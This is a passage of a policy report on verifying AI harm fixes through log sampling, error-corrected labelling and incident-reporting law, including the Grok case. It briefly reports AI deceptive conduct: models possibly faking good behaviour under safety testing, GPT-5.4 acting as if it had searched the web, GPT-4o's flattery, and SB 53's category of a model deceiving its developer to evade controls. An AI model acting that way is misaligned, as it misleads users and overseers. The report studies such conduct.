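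The safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on the claim that the model behaves in the evaluation as it would in real use. They support this claim partly with the judgement that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. They made that judgement in May 2025, and a developer would need fresh evidence for each new model.

Replaying real requests makes tests more like actual use. A company can also compare its test results with its logs. If the tool refuses 99% of harmful requests in tests but only 80% of similar requests from users, the company should rely on the logs.

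## How can sampling show how often the harm still happens?

A company can log millions of outputs a day, too many to read, so it has to estimate how often a harm still happens from a sample. Suppose the invented image tool makes 10 million pictures a day, and the company wants to know what share are sexual pictures of real people. A computer picks 10,000 of one day's pictures, giving each the same chance of being chosen, and reviewers judge each one against a written standard. If they find 10 violations, the estimated rate is 0.1%, or 10,000 pictures a day.

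Another random sample might have contained six or 15 violations, so the company should also publish a confidence interval. For 10 violations in 10,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the company repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The company could report that its tool probably made between 5,000 and 18,000 such pictures that day.

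The sample has to be random because the cases users report to a company aren't typical. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's moral judgements or personal decisions. Users who rated these conversations gave them a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on complaints would miss many of them.

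### Choosing the total

The same harms can produce very different rates, depending on what they are divided by. Santoro gives the example of a hospital, which could divide the injuries linked to an AI system by the number of outputs it produced, the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to it, or the number of patient visits during which it was running. Suppose there were 20 injuries, 1,000 visits, 5,000 decisions and 200,000 outputs (invented figures). The rate would be 2% per visit, 0.4% per decision and 0.01% per output. Santoro adds that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible.

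Chatbot companies also have to choose which total to measure against. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) used two totals to estimate how many people showed signs of crisis.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
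| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* points out that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. If so, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is 560,000. The shares of messages are smaller, probably because most of what a person in crisis types that week is about other things. OpenAI also defined the two suicide figures differently. It counted users only if they gave explicit signs of planning or intent, but it counted messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts too.

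These figures measure users' distress, not harm done by ChatGPT. The figures might have been just as high if every reply had been perfect. To measure the harm, OpenAI would have to report how many people in crisis got a bad reply.

The mix of uses also affects the rate. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations. If programmers used Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even though nobody was safer. After an incident, a company should therefore report the rate for the kind of use that caused the harm, along with the estimated number of harmful outputs, which doesn't shrink when harmless use grows.

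### How many items to label

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 pictures from the repaired tool and find no violations. The 3 ÷ *n* rule for unbroken runs of refusals applies here too. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random pictures are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a sample of 3,000 pictures contains no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.1%. At 10 million pictures a day, that result is consistent with up to 10,000 violations a day.

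To show that a fix reduced the rate, the company needs a sample from before the fix and another from after it. The number of items to label in each period is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate before the fix and *p*₂ the rate after it. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a change when there was none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, the formula gives a sample of about 47,000 items in each period. At 30 seconds an item, reviewing both samples would take nearly 800 hours.

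The more successful a fix is, the smaller the sample needed to verify it. If the rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, about 11,000 items from each period would be enough. So if a company says its fix nearly eliminated a harm, expense is a weak excuse for not measuring the change.

Measuring rarer harms takes larger samples. Wei and colleagues calculated that estimating a rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 9,500 labels, while a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000.

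### When the labels are wrong

Because reviewers are slow and expensive, companies often use an AI model to label the sample. Even a good one can swamp a rare harm with false alarms. Suppose the model catches 90% of violations (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 99.5% of innocent items (its *specificity*). With a true rate of 0.1%, it would report

measured rate = (0.001 × 0.9) + (0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.59%

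The measured rate of 0.59% is almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged items would be wrongly flagged. If a fix then halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall only to 0.54%, and the company might conclude that the fix had barely worked.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem:

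true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is 0.0009 ÷ 0.895, or about 0.1%, which is the correct rate. But the company has to know the model's specificity very precisely. If it assumed 99.5%, the corrected rate would come out at 0.21% when the real figure was 99.4%, and below zero when it was 99.6%. Measuring specificity to within 0.02 percentage points would take nearly half a million innocent items.

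People could do less work by rechecking only the pictures that the model flags, which would be about 590 in a sample of 100,000. This would remove most of the false alarms, as it did when Amazon rechecked its million reports, but it would not find the 10% of violations that the model missed. To estimate those, reviewers would also have to check some of the pictures that the model had cleared.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It said it had to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Its estimate that 0.01% of messages showed possible psychosis or mania is especially sensitive to detection errors. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce that figure even if no user were in crisis. OpenAI's detector could also have missed many real cases. The announcement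 doesn't give the detector's error rates, so nobody outside the company can correct the estimate. OpenAI called the figures initial and warned that they might change materially.

An estimate can have a narrow interval even when many conversations were mislabelled. From 1.5 million Claude conversations in one week of December 2025, Sharma and colleagues estimated that 0.048% contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief because of Claude, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval covers only random variation from sampling, not mistakes by the Claude models that screened and labelled the conversations. In a check, over 95% of the severity labels were within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale, so the model could often have called a moderate case severe. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

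### Sampling where trouble is likelier

A company can get more from the same number of labels by checking suspicious items more often, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the image tool's detector marks 1% of the day's 10 million pictures as suspicious. Reviewers label 2,000 of those and find 100 violations, a rate of 5%. They also label 8,000 of the remaining pictures and find none. The company then weights each group by its share of all pictures:

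estimated rate = (0.01 × 5%) + (0.99 × 0%) = 0.05%

That is about 5,000 violations a day. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, there could be up to 3,700 more among the pictures the detector did not mark. A plain random sample of 10,000 would have contained only about five violations, too few for a useful estimate.

The detector doesn't have to be accurate, because people make the final judgement. Wei and colleagues show that an inaccurate detector wastes reviewers' time but doesn't bias the result. When they used this method to estimate how many personal attacks remained visible in six Reddit communities, it reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

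How much labelling a detector saves depends on how well it separates harmful items from harmless ones. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models. Worsening mood is a useful clue for finding unknown problems, but a difference that small wouldn't reduce the labelling much.

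Another method compares two detectors that work independently. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose users report 400 real violations in a month, a classifier finds 600, and 120 are on both lists. The users caught 120 of the classifier's 600, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all violations, the total was

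400 × 600 ÷ 120 = 2,000

Together the two found 880, so both missed about 1,120. The estimate assumes that being on one list makes a violation no more or less likely to be on the other. But users and classifiers both tend to notice the most blatant pictures. If that had raised the overlap to 300, the estimate would have been only 800. Detectors that specialise in different languages would overlap too little, making the estimate too high. The method also can't count violations that neither detector could ever find. In private chats there may be no second person to report anything, so a company would have to compare two automated detectors, which may well miss the same violations.

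### What developers have measured in real use

OpenAI was slow to look for the problem it described in October 2025. Its investigators had been searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

After retraining GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less frequent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and in difficult conversations about other mental health problems. For emotional reliance on ChatGPT, it estimated a fall of about 80%. These estimates come from real use, so they are more relevant than test scores. But OpenAI didn't publish the rate it started from, and neither did X when it said it had halved violations. If 10% of replies about suicide were poor before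 the retraining, 3.5% would be poor after it. If 60% were poor before, 21% would be poor after. If each of the 1.2 million people a week who showed suicidal intent got one reply that mattered, there would be 42,000 poor replies a week in the first case and 252,000 in the second.

OpenAI also reported that the share of replies meeting its standard rose from 77% to 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It had picked conversations likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of failures in ordinary use. Outside clinicians who rated replies found 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm from the newer model than from GPT-4o. Across all the topics they judged, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so another clinician might have accepted some of the remaining failures.

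OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gives neither the starting rate nor a rate for real use.

Two months later, OpenAI researchers published more informative figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of the company's reasoning models. The table shows how many replies per 100,000 broke the rules in four categories.

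| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

Self-harm is the only one of the four that fell over the whole period, and that fall may be due to chance. The GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000 replies, so a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is only about 26 replies. The 95% interval is roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, which includes the rate for GPT-5.2.

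Replies that encouraged emotional reliance rose from about 12.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 32.1 for GPT-5.4. This rise is a good reason to repeat the measurement after every release, though it doesn't prove that the improvement OpenAI announced in October 2025 had disappeared. That announcement concerned ChatGPT's default model and may have used a different standard.

### Whether the fix caused the fall

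Even a well-measured fall in the rate of a harm may have a cause other than the fix. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions between releases. A company that compared one week before a fix with one week after could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the fix.

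The most reliable method is to compare users who got the fix with users who didn't, over the same days. If the company assigns users to the two groups at random, news coverage, school holidays and passing trends should affect both equally. The company should compare harmful outputs per user, because the fix may change how much people use the tool. Some users will get around their assignment by opening a second account or asking a friend in the other group.

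This method leaves one group exposed to a known fault. A company might justify that for a few days if it was releasing an untested fix in stages anyway, but not for a tool that makes sexual pictures of children. The company could instead compare groups that got the fix at different times, such as users in two countries. That is weaker evidence, since users in the two countries may have behaved differently for other reasons.

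Williams and colleagues developed a method that exposes nobody. They took a random sample of past conversations, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. A company could compare its old and repaired versions in this way, which would extend the replay test from known bad requests to ordinary use. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. (This comparison covers only the categories that both methods measured.)

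The simulation's predictions were sometimes far off. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. For an image tool, the simulation would also miss how users react to a new filter, because it replays what people typed before the filter existed. So a company would still need to sample real use after release.

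### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside OpenAI could verify its October 2025 estimates, because that would require access to a random sample of conversations. Outsiders could only test the product. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the MIT Media Lab found the new model significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises. That supports OpenAI's claim of improvement but doesn't confirm the 65% figure.

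Outside tests can also reveal that a safeguard doesn't work. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that a report reached this conclusion in October 2026 about ChatGPT's parental alerts for teenagers at risk of suicide. Such a finding doesn't show how many families the fault affected.

Outsiders can use public data to make a rough estimate of how often a harm still happens. WildChat is a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. Williams and colleagues had newer models write replies to 100,000 of them and compared the results with rates in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, versus 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent logs. With errors that large, an outsider could tell a common failure from a rare one but couldn't confirm that a fix had halved a failure's rate.

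Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic could review the studies for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not veto findings it disliked. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages, not the conversations themselves.

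That protected users but made labelling errors hard to catch. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld one set of results from Oxford because it suspected a badly worded question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, so the results will overstate the harm. It recommends including an answer such as "nothing notable".

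None of the three groups studied whether a fix had stopped a harm, but an outside team could use the same arrangement to do so. The team would need to define a violation before seeing any results, and someone independent would have to check a sample of Claude's labels against the conversations.

### Harm that a sample misses

Companies leave many conversations out of their samples, often to protect privacy. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and the programming interface, and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. These exclusions make sense for a general study, but a study of the image tool that left out attachments would miss most of the harm, because the victim's picture usually starts as an uploaded photograph. Users who want to hide what they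 are doing may also be more likely to use temporary chats or refuse to share their data.

The company's logs also don't show what happens to a picture after it leaves the service, and they don't cover copies of a model that people run on their own computers.

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare but grave harm. If one output in 10 million gives someone real help with a mass killing, a tool that produces 10 million outputs a day will do so about once a day. A random sample of a million outputs would have about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where rare failures are more likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling, but they warn that past conversations may not contain the situations in which a new model would fail.

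Privacy rules can also remove rare harms from the results. Anthropic's tool drops any category with too few users or conversations, and the company plans to raise the minimum substantially. That is reasonable, because a description of three people's conversations might identify them. But those three could be the most serious cases of the month, so for the worst harms a company should also investigate every case it finds, however low the estimated rate is.

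## What must a developer show after an incident under current law?

When an AI system causes serious harm, its developer may have to tell a public authority within days, or within 24 hours if lives are still at risk. Most of the laws that set these deadlines require the developer to explain what went wrong and what it did in response, but very few require evidence that the harm stopped. The closest are European, and even they mostly place that requirement outside the incident report.

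The table sorts the main rules by what a company has to produce. A single incident can fall under several rules or none.

| What the company must produce | Rule | Who must comply | How fast | Must it show that the fix worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | DSA transparency reports | Online platforms | Every six or twelve months | No |
| An account of events | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | No |
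| An account of events | EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, then updates | Not in the incident report |
| An account of events | California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| An account of events | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Removal of the image | US Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' content | 48 hours from a valid request | No |
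| Measures that work | DSA risk duties | Very large platforms and search engines | Yearly, and before risky launches | Partly, through an auditor |
| Measures that work | UK Online Safety Act | Services that carry users' content, and search engines | No deadline for reporting incidents | Partly, but following Ofcom's code is enough |
| Measures that work | EU ban on nudification tools | Companies that offer the tools, and people who use them | Since 2 December 2026 | Yes, if a regulator challenges the safeguards |
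| Not yet settled | White House accord | Six companies | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | Not yet known |

### Europe's incident reports

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that puts a "high-risk" AI system on the market to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include AI for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that keeps a regulated product safe. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. *Article 73*, a copy of the provision published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives a general limit of 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.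 A company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

After reporting an incident, the company must investigate it without delay, including "a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule helps in checking a fix, because a before-and-after comparison needs the faulty version. But it requires only notice, so a company could notify the authorities and overwrite the faulty version the same day.

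The draft form for these reports, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has boxes for the estimated number of users affected, the likely causes and the actions the company took. It also has a yes-or-no question about whether the company's risk assessment is "still adequate", with space for the results. It has no box for how often the harm happened before and after the fix, so a company could fill it in truthfully on the day it installed a new filter, before anyone knew whether the filter worked.

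The European Commission's draft guidance on the reporting form (2025) lists timely corrective measures by the authorities as one purpose of reporting. A report filed within two days can warn other countries, but it can't contain two months of data. The final report could, but neither the AI Act's reporting article nor the draft form requires it to. The Commission took comments on both drafts until 7 November 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

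Article 73's reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but in practice it probably covers very little yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also postponed the provisions that define a high-risk system, so it is hard to see which systems a company would have to report on before then. Systems already on the market when the requirements begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, except those meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

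The amendment also changes who receives some reports. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms. Makers of high-risk systems in those groups report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Grok belongs to both groups, but a general image tool is not normally high-risk, so the sexual images of January 2026 would not have triggered a report under Article 73.

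### The code for the most capable models

Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them" to the AI Office (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). The EU's code of practice offers a voluntary way to comply. The experts who led its drafting wrote, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. The Commission could enforce the obligations from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

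The European Commission's (2025) chapter on safety and security gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including any "failures or circumventions" of the safeguards, and any related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 that follows the same list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

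Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model contributed to a death. It must send the first report by 11 March and an update by 8 April. On 1 May it installs a new filter and treats the incident as resolved, so the final report is due by 30 June. The code defines "resolved" as having "adopted corrective measures" to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. The company can therefore close the case when it adopts the measures, whether or not they work. It would have time in those 60 days to sample logs and see whether the harm had continued, but the code's list of what the report must contain does not include the result.

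The code does require evidence of effect in another document, the "Model Report". Each company must send this report to the AI Office before releasing a model, justify in it why the risks are acceptable, and update it if a serious incident materially undermines that justification. The report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited", meaning pushed to show everything it can do. It must also include test results and at least five random examples from each relevant test. Independent evaluators should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. These requirements are close to the pairing of capability tests and safeguard tests described earlier, and they are the most demanding evidence requirements in any of the incident rules.

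The code also has gaps. The company decides whether an incident has undermined its justification, and it only has to finish the update in a "reasonable amount of time". The public sees at most a summary. The four risks every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images are only among the examples companies should consider when looking for further risks, so a company could reasonably conclude that a scandal like Grok's falls outside the code.

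### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

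The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A complete report need not mention a fix. Only four kinds of incident qualify: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes such a risk materially greater. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, so sexual deepfakes would not qualify however many there were.

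Another part of SB 53, which may matter more for claims about fixes, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. A large developer that announced a repair it knew had failed could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This gives companies a reason to measure whether a fix worked before announcing it, though it could equally lead them to announce less.

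New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report. Neither law requires them to show that a fix worked. That makes sense for an emergency alert, since officials don't need detailed statistics to warn hospitals, but neither state requires a later report with that evidence.

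China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to promptly remove unlawful output, retrain or adjust its model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities, according to a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not name a repair to the model as part of the duty. The survey's summary of the Chinese rules includes no requirement to show that the retraining worked.

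### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act, the US law against publishing intimate images without consent, also requires platforms to remove them. Since 19 May 2026, a platform that hosts users' content has had to take down such an image, including a deepfake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements. Its advice to victims, reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), simply describes the duty as covering the images "and copies of the images". A cropped or re-edited version may not be identical, so a victim may have to send another request, which starts another 48 hours.

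The first enforcement step came almost at once. Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the FTC had sent a dozen websites warning letters, which urge compliance but are not formal cases. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. Enforcement therefore depends on victims noticing both that an image has appeared and that the platform has not removed it.

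The 48-hour limit is a real improvement for victims over an unanswered complaint form, but compliance with it is weak evidence that an AI harm was fixed. The law doesn't require platforms to report how many requests they received, how many they met or how many people had already seen the images. It also doesn't regulate the tool that made the images, and a standalone generator that never publishes anything probably has no removal duty, because it doesn't mainly host what users share.

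### Duties to have measures that work

The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures in response and pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. The DSA has no deadline for reporting an AI incident.

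"Effective" describes an outcome, so an auditor who took the word seriously would ask for measurements beyond the removal counts in the platform's transparency reports. For AI built into a very large platform, the recitals of the July amendment (the explanatory text that guides how courts and officials read a law) make these assessments and audits the "first point of entry". But if a company leaves a tool out of its assessment, the auditor has no measures to judge, although the AI Office can still open its own investigation. X's three published risk assessments did not cover Grok. A feature that goes wrong just after an audit may also go unaudited for a year.

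Britain's Online Safety Act similarly requires services to use proportionate measures to "effectively mitigate and manage" the risks identified in their own assessments of illegal content, and to "swiftly take down" illegal content once they know of it. For intimate images, the new limit described earlier is 48 hours. The Act imposes no general duty to report AI incidents to Ofcom, so Ofcom has to demand the information, as it did from Meta, TikTok and X.

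The British standard is weaker than it first appears, because the Act treats a company as complying if it takes the measures that Ofcom's codes of practice recommend. This gives small services certainty about what to do, but it also lets a company satisfy a duty to effectively reduce risk by installing the recommended system. If the system doesn't reduce the harm, the remedy is for Ofcom to rewrite its code, which takes much longer than changing a filter.

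### The ban on nudification tools

The EU's ban on nudification tools and tools that make child abuse material applies to the system itself, so a company can breach it before anyone posts a picture. A general-purpose tool can fall under the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards.

Under the amending regulation's recitals, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material in each specific case, taking account of foreseeable attempts to get round them. This is the closest any text in the table comes to requiring proof. The recitals' examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters, abuse detection and procedures for acting on complaints. A company can therefore cite its bans and takedowns as part of its defence, but they don't show that the tool has become less likely to make the material.

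The regulation doesn't define "sufficiently", so somebody will have to argue about its meaning in a real case. Its scope is also narrower than the public debate about Grok. It covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts. Many of the Grok images that outsiders counted showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the estimate of three million images doesn't show how many would have broken the ban. A company could honestly report near-total compliance while producing pictures that the Canadian Commissioner would regard as abuse.

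Testing such tools is legally risky. For child abuse material, the recitals treat adversarial testing to check compliance with the ban as legitimate, but only where national law provides a defence.

The AI Office will enforce the ban against Grok and similar systems. It can inspect premises, order access to a system, require a company to keep its data, and appoint outside experts, which would let it run the tests itself. If a company offers commitments, the Office can make them binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them or supplied misleading information. But after a finding of non-compliance, the company's own report need only be "a description of the measures it has taken". Fines of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of continued non-compliance may do more to make the company check that the measures work.

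### The promised auditors

Six companies have agreed to do more than US law requires. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The promise implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

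An auditor could sample a company's logs to check whether a fix had reduced the harm, which the incident rules mostly do not require. The auditor could instead check that the company has a safety team, a written procedure and a signature on each form. Which check happens depends on the standards and on whether companies publish the findings.

New York City's law on AI in hiring requires employers to publish the results of bias audits but not to correct the problems the audits find. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) quotes critics who say employers can comply by publishing superficial results or by adding a human reviewer to the process. Audits under the White House accord could fall short in the same ways, and companies are also free to leave the accord.

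### What companies do after an incident

Before most of these rules applied, the large developers had published little about how they would report an incident. The Future of Life Institute's survey found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It did find Anthropic's ban counts and the case studies of misuse that several companies publish. OpenAI told the institute that it had plans for AI safety incidents and could withdraw a model worldwide, as it had done in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could return to an earlier model within 12 hours and had tested this. Returning to an earlier version is easier to verify than adding a new filter, because the earlier version's behaviour is already on record, but it helps only if that version didn't have the fault.

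Xiao and colleagues studied what followed 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public database of AI controversies, up to December 2024. They sorted the responses by goal into four categories, and one incident could fall into several.

| Goal | Share of incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the harm | 54% | Public statements, protests |
| Assigning responsibility | 47% | Investigations, outside audits |
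| Providing a remedy | 15% | Compensation |
| Changing the system | 28% | New laws or policies |

The most common response was a communication from the organisation responsible, which occurred in 541 incidents. Only 6% of incidents involved compensation, and in 4% the company withdrew a product or feature. Xiao and colleagues conclude that most responses stop at symbolic steps. That may be too harsh, because when they read the incidents themselves, they found some tangible result in 671 (63%). However, their definition of a tangible result was broad and included investigations that led to consequences.

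The small percentages are also uncertain. GPT-4 Turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, labelled most of the incidents and matched human judgements on the type of response 87% of the time. A 4% share is about 42 incidents, so if the model had wrongly marked 2% of the others as withdrawals, about 20 of those 42 would be mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that news reports can also miss internal repairs, so a company that quietly retrained its model might appear to have done nothing.

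*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection of 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article per entry. The researchers used a language model to help classify the responses in 6,893 of them. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover much of what they found, so they added four categories: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. In each database, between 77% and 81% of the classified entries contained at least one response in these new categories.

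That high share doesn't measure how often harms were repaired, since the additions include both a company restricting its product and a company denying that anything went wrong. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong people's exposure to harm by delaying the feedback that regulators and courts need. They also say their data can't show whether any response "reduced harm, prevented recurrence, or improved recovery", or even whether a company did what it announced. An entry may record only a promise or advice to users. They leave it to later research to find out which responses work. That research would need figures that most of the incident reports described above don't have to include.

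## What evidence should a regulator demand after an incident?

In March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam had to decide whether the repairs to Grok worked. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, asked the court to stop Grok from undressing people without their consent. xAI and X agreed that Grok should not do this, and their lawyers had written that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that it still could, so the dispute was almost entirely about evidence.

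According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the companies described the safeguards they had added to Grok in January. Offlimits submitted a video of a real man undressing, which it had made with Grok from a photograph of him on 9 March. The companies repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok on X now refused them, but the judge ruled that this was not enough to remove the doubt about the safeguards. The judge also noted that the companies called it impossible to make child abuse images with Grok while conceding that nobody could guarantee full compliance. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, saying such tests were prohibited. It was also unclear why the January measures covered X and the Grok website but apparently not the standalone app.

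The judge banned xAI from digitally undressing people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and barred X from offering Grok while Grok was in breach of that ban. Each company faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

One video is enough to show that a fix is incomplete, but not how often it fails. In interim proceedings, Offlimits only had to make a breach plausible. The companies could have answered the video with a measured failure rate, but the judgment doesn't record one.

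### What the file should contain

A regulator can ask for better evidence than either side brought to Amsterdam. The table lists ten parts of an evidence file.

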